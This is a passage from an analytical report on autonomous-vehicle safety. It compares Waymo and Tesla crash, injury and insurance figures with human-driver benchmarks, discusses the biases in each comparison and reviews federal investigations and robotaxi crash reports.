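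The choice of benchmark matters because San Francisco contributes about 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. If the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, replaced Waymo's benchmark there, the expected total would fall to about 625, and Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 71%. The 71% figure is probably too low, since the IIHS area includes many easier miles.

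Waymo's injury rate raises some doubt about the human benchmark, though. Human drivers are supposedly more than three times as likely to have an injury crash per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate rises only from 0.56 in Phoenix to 0.67 in San Francisco. Its highest rate, 0.86, is in Los Angeles, where the human benchmark is the second lowest. Perhaps the extra danger in San Francisco comes mostly from crashes the software is good at avoiding, such as those at intersections, and the benchmark may also be too high.

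### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Waymo reports that over 25 million driverless miles, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. EVwire mentions a later Swiss Re study that found similar reductions when Waymo entered new cities.

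This was a joint project, not an outside audit. Waymo published it, and one of its authors was Scanlon, who led Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler. Still, claims depend partly on who was at fault, and the crash counts don't measure that.

Waymo's cars having better brakes and safety features, because they are newer than most cars on the road, accounts for little of its advantage in claims. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The newer human-driven cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than average.

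### How fair is the comparison?

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this benchmark because it aims to measure the effect of replacing driving as it is now. Teoh and colleagues consider that effect a legitimate question, but a different one from how well a person could drive. A sober, attentive driver, like the one NIEON models, would have a lower crash rate than average. Nobody can calculate that rate, because mileage data don't record who was paying attention.

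Professional drivers might be a fairer benchmark for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services, but it drew on only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data allow this comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes.

Waymo's cars also spend a lot of time on slow streets. In the IIHS study, 48% of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower crashes hurt fewer people, so this could exaggerate the software's advantage, particularly in serious injuries. Waymo's location adjustment helps, but one of its cells can contain both a quiet residential street and a 45 mph road, and the human mileage data aren't broken down by speed limit. Time of day may have the opposite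 effect. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and neither analysis adjusts for this.

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them for a meaningful result. Waymo stopped freeway trips in November after the construction-zone incidents. Human drivers in the cities IIHS studied had 22% of their police-reported crashes on interstates and freeways, so the comparison omits a substantial part of ordinary driving.

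Empty cars are another complication. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A crash has fewer people to injure when one of the cars is empty. Jang found injuries in 66% of the human crashes studied but only 28% of comparable driverless ones. Among driverless cars with someone aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This is a good reason to be cautious about the injury figures, but Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

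Waymo runs the hub and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, including a list of every crash, so outsiders can find mistakes. In its October 2024 release, Waymo thanked two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for feedback that led to changes. In that release, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It also introduced the location adjustment, which improved its results.

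The IIHS study is a stronger safeguard, although it is not completely independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, and they relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these when given just the companies' descriptions.

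Some harm doesn't involve a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge Today notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. The crash figures do include cases where another vehicle hits a Waymo car stopped in the road, as Waymo points out in reply to a related objection, but none of these figures would include a patient who reaches the hospital late because of a stopped car. Judging this kind of harm would require records from fire departments and ambulance services.

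### Deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles through 2024. The human drivers in their data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance, so finding none is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

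At the same human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. This is higher than RAND's death rate would give, partly because the human rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo had three crashes with a confirmed serious injury or death, and the hub does not show how many of those were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have only about a 0.25% chance of no fatal crashes, so if Waymo had none, that would be strong evidence of fewer deaths. The evidence would be weak if all three were fatal, because the same fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The estimate of six is rough, as it comes from whole metropolitan areas and leaves out Atlanta. Waymo could settle much of the question by publishing the number of fatal crashes.

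## What do crashes under Tesla's supervised system show?

Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) have about half as many serious crashes per mile as manually driven Teslas on the same kinds of road. Some of that gap may come from when customers choose to use the software. The figures also don't measure how safe the software would be without a driver supervising it.

### Tesla's figures

The October 2026 edition of Tesla's quarterly FSD safety report covers 12 months of driving in North America, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Customers drove 9.48 billion miles with the software engaged and had 1,579 major collisions.

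| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD (Supervised) | 6.01 million | 1.76 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 0.69 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 0.85 million | 0.29 million (estimate) |
| US average (Tesla's estimate) | 0.66 million | 0.23 million (estimate) |

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor collision sets off no restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts both kinds regardless of fault.

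These definitions work well for crashes between cars but can miss harm to people outside them. A car weighs more than 20 times as much as an adult, so hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph slows the car by less than 2 mph. Unless a restraint deploys, the collision counts as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian dies. Tesla acknowledges in its explanation of the method that some fatal crashes involve no deployment or are difficult to detect.

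### The driver's share of the record

If FSD starts to turn left in front of an oncoming car and the driver brakes in time, Tesla records those miles as collision-free, although FSD alone would have crashed. If the driver brakes too late, the crash counts against FSD, because Tesla includes any collision in which FSD was active during the five seconds before impact.

In its European safety dashboard, Tesla credits its low collision rates to the supervised system as a whole, including the driver's ability to take over. It argues that driving this way can be safer than manual driving "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection".

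Some of Tesla's European tests show how much a driver can contribute. From June to November 2025, its trained drivers repeatedly took the software around difficult routes in six cities, none of which Tesla had used for training. Each traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk counted as a test, and the software failed if the driver had to take over. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests, a pass rate of about 99% and no safety-critical events. But a 1% failure rate means roughly 2,300 failed tests in 611 runs, or nearly four on a typical 23-mile route. There may have been fewer takeovers, since one takeover at a busy intersection could fail several tests. Still, the drivers deserve some of the credit for the lack of safety-critical events, and Tesla's customers have to do the same job without their training.

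It is harder to measure how well customers supervise the software. In about two months of late 2025, the software made 513 million lane changes in North America. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver to pay attention within the previous seven seconds. Tesla considers this fairly low rate evidence of high attentiveness, but it includes only lapses that the car detected, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

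### Adjusting for the roads

The European dashboard also has the most detailed collision data Tesla has published. Its tables compare FSD on North American roads from January to October 2025 with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The last column below is the incidence rate ratio, the FSD crash rate divided by the manual rate.

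| Road | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual major collisions | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 | 142 | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.55 |
| Arterial roads | 201 | 29 | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.31 |
| Urban collectors | 423 | 162 | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.50 |
| Local roads | 82 | 49 | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.39 |

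Arterials are main roads for through traffic, and urban collectors are busy streets within a town. The bottom row totals the others. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million, while manual drivers had 0.507 per million. The ratio is 0.39, which means 61% fewer collisions per mile with FSD.

That overall result is better than the result on three of the four kinds of road, because 63% of FSD miles are on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Manual drivers have 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.75 on other roads, so even software that made no difference to safety would look safer if people used it mostly on highways.

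To remove this effect, multiply the FSD miles on each kind of road by the manual crash rate there:

(1,206 × 0.213) + (201 × 0.459) + (423 × 0.760) + (82 × 0.999) ≈ 753

Manual drivers would have had about 753 major collisions over the same mix of roads, compared with 382 for FSD. That is a ratio of 0.51, so accounting for the road mix lowers the reduction from 61% to 49%. Applying the FSD crash rates to the manual miles instead gives almost the same ratio, 0.52.

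Tesla's October report needs a similar correction. Its figures suggest that FSD has a third as many major collisions as manual driving, but they combine all roads. The correction should be smaller now, because city driving has grown to 42% of FSD miles, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). If the mix of roads in manual driving hasn't changed, FSD would have roughly 40% as many major collisions on that same mix, rather than a third.

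The dashboard also contains some evidence that the software improved. On urban collectors, the major-collision rate with FSD fell 43% from 2024 to 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. On highways the FSD rate rose 17%, but the 2024 data included only 29 collisions, so the rise could easily be chance.

### When drivers switch the software on and off

One trip can be much more dangerous than another on the same kind of road, but Tesla says in the dashboard that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as "observational associations under stratified exposure conditions, not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

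A made-up example shows how much this could matter. The manual rate on urban collectors is 0.76 major collisions per million miles. Suppose half of those miles are easy, with a rate of 0.38, and half are hard, perhaps because of rain or heavy traffic, with a rate of 1.14. Now suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, but customers do 80% of their FSD driving in easy conditions. Their crash rate would be

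(0.8 × 0.38) + (0.2 × 1.14) = 0.53

That is 30% below the manual rate, even though the software had no effect on safety. In this example, FSD would match Tesla's actual ratio of 0.50 only if customers never used it in hard conditions. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could therefore explain a good part of the gap. They could explain all of it only if drivers almost always avoided using FSD in hard conditions, or if the difference in danger between hard and easy conditions were larger than this example assumes.

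Drivers also choose when to switch the software off. A careful driver might take over before a confusing construction zone, so the hardest mile of the trip counts as manual driving. If the driver crashes more than five seconds after taking over, the crash is also counted as manual.

The bias could also make Tesla's tables understate how much FSD helps an alert driver. People may turn FSD on because they are tired or have been drinking, and then supervise it badly.

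The cars are not quite the same either. The FSD figures cover only cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures cover all Teslas with active safety features, many of them older. Tesla is also making the manual group harder to define. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), a new feature lets the driving software step in to avoid a collision while the customer is driving manually.

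Tesla's own regional data show that circumstances can matter as much as FSD appears to. On highways, manual Tesla drivers in Europe have 45% fewer major collisions per mile than those in North America. Tesla found the same reduction when it compared FSD with manual driving on North American highways.

### Results from Europe and Australia

Tesla's engineering fleet drove about a million miles with FSD in Europe without a collision, though the dashboard also gives the distance as 793,000 miles. Even a million miles is too few to prove much, because ordinary European customers driving by hand on the same mix of roads would average about one collision, major or minor, over that distance and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's trained staff also drove about 2 million miles by hand without a collision.

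The results from European customers are better evidence. Between April and August 2026, these customers had 12 collisions in 63 million miles with FSD, compared with 627 in about 805 million miles of manual driving with active safety features. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's conclusion that manual driving had 4.1 times as many crashes per mile as FSD. The July figure was 5.2.

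Highways account for 64% of these FSD miles and 45% of the manual ones, so road mix affects this comparison too. For the same mix of roads, FSD's advantage is a factor of 3.1 to 3.4. With only 12 collisions, the true factor could be anywhere from about two to six.

The gap is smaller in Australia and New Zealand. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* gives Tesla's figures for the year to September 2026, when customers drove about 100 million miles with FSD and had 40% fewer collisions than manual drivers with active safety features. The comparable reduction in North America is 61%, counting both major and minor collisions and not adjusting for the types of road driven. techAU also notes that the insurer Zurich now offers Australian customers a discount for using FSD. This suggests Zurich expects fewer claims from them, but the discount could be profitable either because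 the software prevents crashes or because careful people are more likely to use it.

European customers also use a more cautious version under closer supervision. The RDW first approved it in April 2026, and Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* explains that an authority tests every update before release, and that the car checks the driver's attention more strictly than in the US. Tesla now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system across the bloc. France, which rejected the system in July, now plans to vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

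### The claim of nine times fewer crashes

In its October report, Tesla emphasizes a larger number, nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. Tesla's table shows that this number combines two differences, only the second of which involves FSD. Manual drivers in Teslas with active safety features travel 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, and FSD customers travel about three times as far as those manual drivers.

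Following a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized an earlier version of this comparison in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA. They objected that the average vehicle on American roads is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla had already called the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" and said that the US average merely reinforces it. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it doesn't justify advertising the bigger number from the comparison with the US average.

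The senators also object that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. It counts airbag deployments in its own cars, but takes the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Some of those crashes set off no airbags. Tesla chose this sample because it is closest in severity to a major collision. The main alternatives were a broader sample, in which about 72% of crashes only damaged property, and a database of fatal crashes. The senators reply that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments.

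Tesla's baseline of 1.5 major collisions per million miles looks too high. In the human benchmark that Waymo uses for city streets, airbags in a driver's own car deploy about 1.1 times per million miles, and a national average that includes freeways should be lower. Tesla's definition of a major collision also covers other restraints, which accounts for some of the difference. Tesla admits that its assumptions could skew the estimate in either direction.

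Another criticism is that the five-second window is too short. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and the senators worry that the software may behave dangerously and force a driver to take over more than five seconds before the impact. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. Neither limit is ideal. A car at 35 mph covers more than a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the longer window will include some crashes that have nothing to do with the software.

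If Tesla's shorter window left out many crashes, the federal count should be much higher than Tesla's. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the federal reports for January to September 2026, or about 1,270 a year. That figure includes crashes with the older Autopilot system, while Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions with FSD alone. The comparison is rough, because Tesla's count includes Canada and Mexico and crashes in which any kind of restraint deployed, but it gives no sign that Tesla's count misses a large number of crashes.

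Motorhead also argues that FSD is becoming less safe, because airbag crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Tesla's figures suggest the opposite. Teslarati cited 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision from earlier in the year, and the October figure is 6.0 million.

The senators' last main objection is that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. This matters for the comparison with the US average, which uses police records. It should matter less for the comparison between FSD and manual driving, since both depend on the same equipment, unless FSD crashes are more likely to destroy it.

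### Fatal crashes in the federal reports

The federal driver-assistance file lists more crashes every few months. Tesla reported 264 for September 2026, its highest monthly total, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. The article also cites Electrek's count of 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, including 69 fatal crashes. Tesla's customers now drive many more miles with the software, so the rising count doesn't show that crashes per mile are rising.

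*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported four fatal crashes in July. North American customers averaged about 790 million miles a month with FSD over the year, a distance that would involve about nine deaths at the usual American rate. Four fatal crashes is therefore not alarming in itself, but it isn't reassuring either, because Teslas are newer than most cars, customers use FSD heavily on highways, and some reports arrive late. A comparison with manually driven Teslas would be more useful, but Tesla's collision tables don't list deaths separately.

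Crash totals don't show whether the software caused a particular crash. Before dawn on 31 May 2026, a Model 3 hit an overturned truck and a man who had stopped to help on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida. The man and two of the Tesla's passengers died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged and that the car was travelling at 71 mph before the crash. In September, a Model Y left a road in El Dorado Hills, California, hit a tree and caught fire, killing three of the four people inside. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* notes that Tesla also reported driver assistance as engaged in this crash, but that these reports don't establish that the software caused either one.

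In two earlier crashes, in Arizona and Florida in October 2025, other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped on freeways. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* suggests that the software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped the car because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. Braking for no reason would be a serious fault, while stopping for an unresponsive driver would be a safety feature working as designed, though stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

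Investigators know more about a crash in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 went straight through an intersection where it had to turn and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's method would still count this crash against FSD if the system was active within the last five seconds before impact, even though the driver was accelerating.

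Tesla's collision figures could also undercount deaths. On 22 October, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, and the driver told authorities that FSD was on, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes pile up in California*. The figures may leave out this death if the impact didn't trigger a restraint.

### What Tesla redacts

Outsiders usually can't tell what the software did before a crash, because Tesla withholds its description of what happened. *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, Artvoice's article on the data for May 2026, reports that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 driver-assistance crash reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

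Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was within its operating domain, calling all of this confidential business information. Without the version, readers can't tell FSD from Autopilot or check whether a new release has fewer crashes than the last. It is also often unclear whether the Tesla made a mistake or another driver ran into it, because the narrative is withheld. In their letter, the senators point out that NHTSA's chief counsel rules on these confidentiality claims, and ask why the agency accepts them.

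Outsiders can read at least some of the narratives for Tesla's robotaxi crashes, which are in the automated-driving file. Motorhead used them to identify crashes in which a remote operator was driving. So Tesla has released accounts of crashes involving its own taxis but withheld nearly all accounts of crashes involving customers' cars.

### Federal investigations

NHTSA has been investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility since October 2024, when it knew of four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that the agency was examining nine crashes and that a recall could cover 3.2 million vehicles. In these crashes, the cameras failed to detect hazards in conditions such as fog or glare, and the software didn't alert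 the driver quickly enough. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine.

Supervision offers less protection against this kind of failure. A driver who sees the car approaching a red light has a few seconds to notice that it isn't slowing. In fog, the driver may not see the hazard any sooner than the cameras detect it, and needs a warning that the cameras' view has deteriorated.

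In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.88 million vehicles. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

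NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports its driver-assistance crashes, according to TechRadar. Tesla reported the Naples crash in a five-day notice, the form for a fatal accident, but the notice appeared among the September filings, more than three months after the three deaths.

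## What does Tesla's driverless record show so far?

Tesla's driverless taxis have probably had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but they have not driven far enough to show whether they do as well as Waymo's. There is almost no evidence yet about serious injuries. The best-known criticism, that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people do, is based on the service's first seven months, when an employee still rode in every car.

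### Crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla began gradually removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. In June, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*, trackers had spotted 31 Tesla robotaxis on the road in the previous week, and only 14 were driverless. Tesla filed 43 robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA for July 2025 to September 2026. Of these, Motorhead counts 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without.

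Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the crashes, then released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists the first 17, all in Austin with a safety monitor in the car. In seven of them, somebody ran into a robotaxi that was standing still or creeping forward. For example, a pedicab clipped one car's mirror at a red light, and a turning city bus sideswiped another car. In five, the software drove the car into something stationary: a metal chain, a trailer hitch sticking into the street, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. Remote operators were driving in two more. The other three involved a dog, a car reversing in a parking lot and a punctured tire.

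Most of this is minor, and Waymo has recalled cars for hitting similar chains and poles. Two of the 17 crashes caused injuries, both minor. But crash reports can make the software look safer than it is, because they leave out mistakes that don't end in a crash, and a monitor in the car can prevent some crashes. Weeks after the launch, NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of robotaxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

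### Four times as many crashes as humans?

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided the robotaxis' estimated 800,000 miles by that number to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far.

The two figures count different things. Tesla's definition of a minor collision requires the car's speed to change by at least 5 mph, while the federal reports include much lighter contact. Three of the 14 crashes could not have met Tesla's definition, because the robotaxi touched a stationary object at 4 mph or less. Several others probably didn't either.

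A fairer comparison would include only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. When the IIHS researchers applied that test to other companies' robotaxi crashes, 22% passed. If the same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would pass, the calculation is

14 × 0.22 ≈ 3.1 crashes, and 3.1 ÷ 0.8 million miles ≈ 3.9 per million miles

The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06, so the fourfold excess disappears.

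This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that 22% is the right share for Tesla. The IIHS studied reports up to 2024, before NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of the lightest crashes, so a larger share of Tesla's reports may be serious enough to count. The human rate also came from several cities, and in Austin it was 3.48. Even if 22% were right, three crashes in 800,000 miles would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles.

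By Tesla's descriptions, two of the 14 crashes caused injuries, and perhaps four more, such as the bus sideswipe and the tow truck, might have led an ordinary driver to file a report. That gives a rough range of two to six crashes, or 2.5 to 7.5 per million miles, which includes the human rate.

The mileage is uncertain too. Gioino's estimate is based on a count of 700,000 paid miles through November. That count may leave out miles driven without a passenger, yet two of the July 2025 crashes happened in cars with no passengers. By July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 2.5 million miles, including 380,000 without a monitor, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*. Nineteen reports over the remaining 2.1 million monitored miles would be about nine per million, roughly half of Gioino's rate. But the 2.5 million may include robotaxis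 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver sits at the wheel and crashes go into the driver-assistance file.

The claim that Tesla's robotaxis were four times worse than humans doesn't hold up, but the data from these months don't show that they were safer either. The service combined the software, a monitor and remote operators, and its crash rate may have been about average.

### The driverless crash reports

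The 24 driverless reports begin in May 2026. Motorhead counts three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. It argues that crashes are growing faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage announcements suggest otherwise. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla's driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles by 22 July and one million by 3 September. Motorhead itself puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September.

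If the cars had driven about half a million miles by the end of July, their rate of reported crashes fell from 18 per million miles up to then to about 10 per million in August and September. There were so few crashes that the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise.

Over the whole period, the rate is about 12 reports per million driverless miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 in the IIHS data before the researchers removed minor crashes, and the rules then required more reporting. Tesla's cars therefore seem to hit things, or get hit, more often than Waymo's did. These rates are weak evidence about injuries, because a fleet can have many parking-lot scrapes and few serious crashes.

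In most of the 43 reports, with and without monitors, the robotaxi was moving slowly. Its median speed before the crash was 1 mph and its highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. These figures don't include the other vehicle's speed, so a stopped robotaxi hit by a car going 40 mph is recorded at 0 mph. None of the crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

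Four of the reports involve Cybercabs in the Austin taxi service. One, with a monitor aboard, drove into a water-filled pothole in a parking lot. Another, carrying a passenger, went over a raised concrete edge, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at up to 3 mph. Other vehicles hit the remaining two. Nobody was hurt, but a car that crosses a sidewalk by mistake could hit someone even at walking pace.

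### When a remote operator drives

In five of the 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi remotely. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator then drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the other three, which happened after driverless service began. One car hit a tree stump in Houston in May. In August, a car in Dallas touched a parked SUV while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and one in Austin hit a dumpster in an alley. Both August crashes happened at about 1 mph or less, with nobody in the car.

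Motorhead found that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two reports it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. Anyone who relied on the coded data without reading the descriptions would have blamed the software for the operator's mistake.

Waymo uses its remote staff differently. In February 2026, the company told Senator Markey that they give the software advice, which it can accept or reject, but do not drive the cars. The one exception is that a trained employee can move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, with the steering limited to fixed angles, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator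 driving.

A car that stops in an alley and waits has arguably made the safe stop that Level 4 requires, so remote driving afterwards doesn't disqualify Tesla's system from Level 4, as Motorhead accepts. But remote driving makes the safety record harder to interpret, because crash data don't include trips that the software failed to finish and a remote operator rescued without a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often this happens. Operators probably have little effect on the crash rate if they take over once in 10,000 miles, but they may be doing much of the difficult driving if they take over several times a day in each car.

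### Speeding near schools

Crash reports don't include cars that speed past a school without hitting anyone. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition that alleged Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones and linked to three videos as evidence. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a review on 9 October covering about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis. The resume lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries.

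NHTSA has not yet found a defect and is still reviewing the petition to decide whether to investigate. The allegation still matters because pedestrian collisions are too rare to show how the cars behave around children. Speed is much easier to check, and Tesla could settle the question by publishing its cars' speeds in school zones.

### The October safety report

In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that the driverless fleet had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He added that any reports involved other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. That is hard to reconcile with the collision with a tree stump in Houston in May, unless that car had a monitor aboard.

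Live in the Future calculated that human drivers, at 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, would average 1.06 over that distance and have a 35% chance of none. It found that Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.

Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, in October, covered nearly three times that distance. According to Tesla Mag, the company reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck in 3.1 million driverless miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

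About 68% of the miles were in Austin and 95% in Texas. The cars drove 862,000 miles at night but only 113,000 miles, less than 4% of the total, in the rain. Tesla left out the Bay Area because its cars there have safety drivers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

### Who hit whom first

Tesla's figure of zero injuries depends on counting an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact in the collision. Tesla gives an example of a crash this excludes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in one of the other vehicles went to hospital. Few people would blame the robotaxi, and leaving the crash out is reasonable if the estimate for human drivers leaves out similar ones.

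Tesla's estimate for human drivers probably isn't limited to crashes in which the human driver struck first. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the estimate as drawn from local police crash data and crash investigations, and doesn't mention first contact. The estimate's size also suggests that it includes crashes where somebody else hit the human driver. It works out to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, which counts every crash a driver is involved in. If Tesla's figure covered only crashes in which the human driver struck first, the rate for all injury crashes might be nearly six per million, well above Waymo's benchmark.

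If about half of the 9.1 crashes would meet the first-contact rule, the fair comparison is zero crashes for Tesla and about 4.6 for human drivers. Without the rule, the SUV crash counts, and the comparison is at least one for Tesla and 9.1 for human drivers.

In September, a Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal file classes the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Motorhead lists one hospitalization among the driverless crashes of August and September, presumably this one.

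No other vehicle was involved, so the first-contact rule does not obviously exclude the crash. Tesla says its safety report includes every collision it reports to NHTSA. Perhaps the company doesn't accept the rider's claim as an injury, or doesn't count hitting a pothole as a collision. One could argue for leaving it out, since police crash data on human drivers are unlikely to include a passenger's sore back from a pothole. But the federal file contains an injury report that Tesla's total does not, and readers of the safety report should know why.

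### What zero crashes can prove

Human drivers with 9.1 expected injury crashes would have about a 0.01% chance of having none (e^(−9.1), by the formula behind RAND's 275 million miles). A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes, which is Waymo's reduction, would average 1.64 and have a 19% chance of having none. The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes, using the human rate of 0.21 per million miles from Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries.

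| Outcome over 3.1 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Chance of none with 82% fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 9.1 | 0.01% | 19% |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | 48% |
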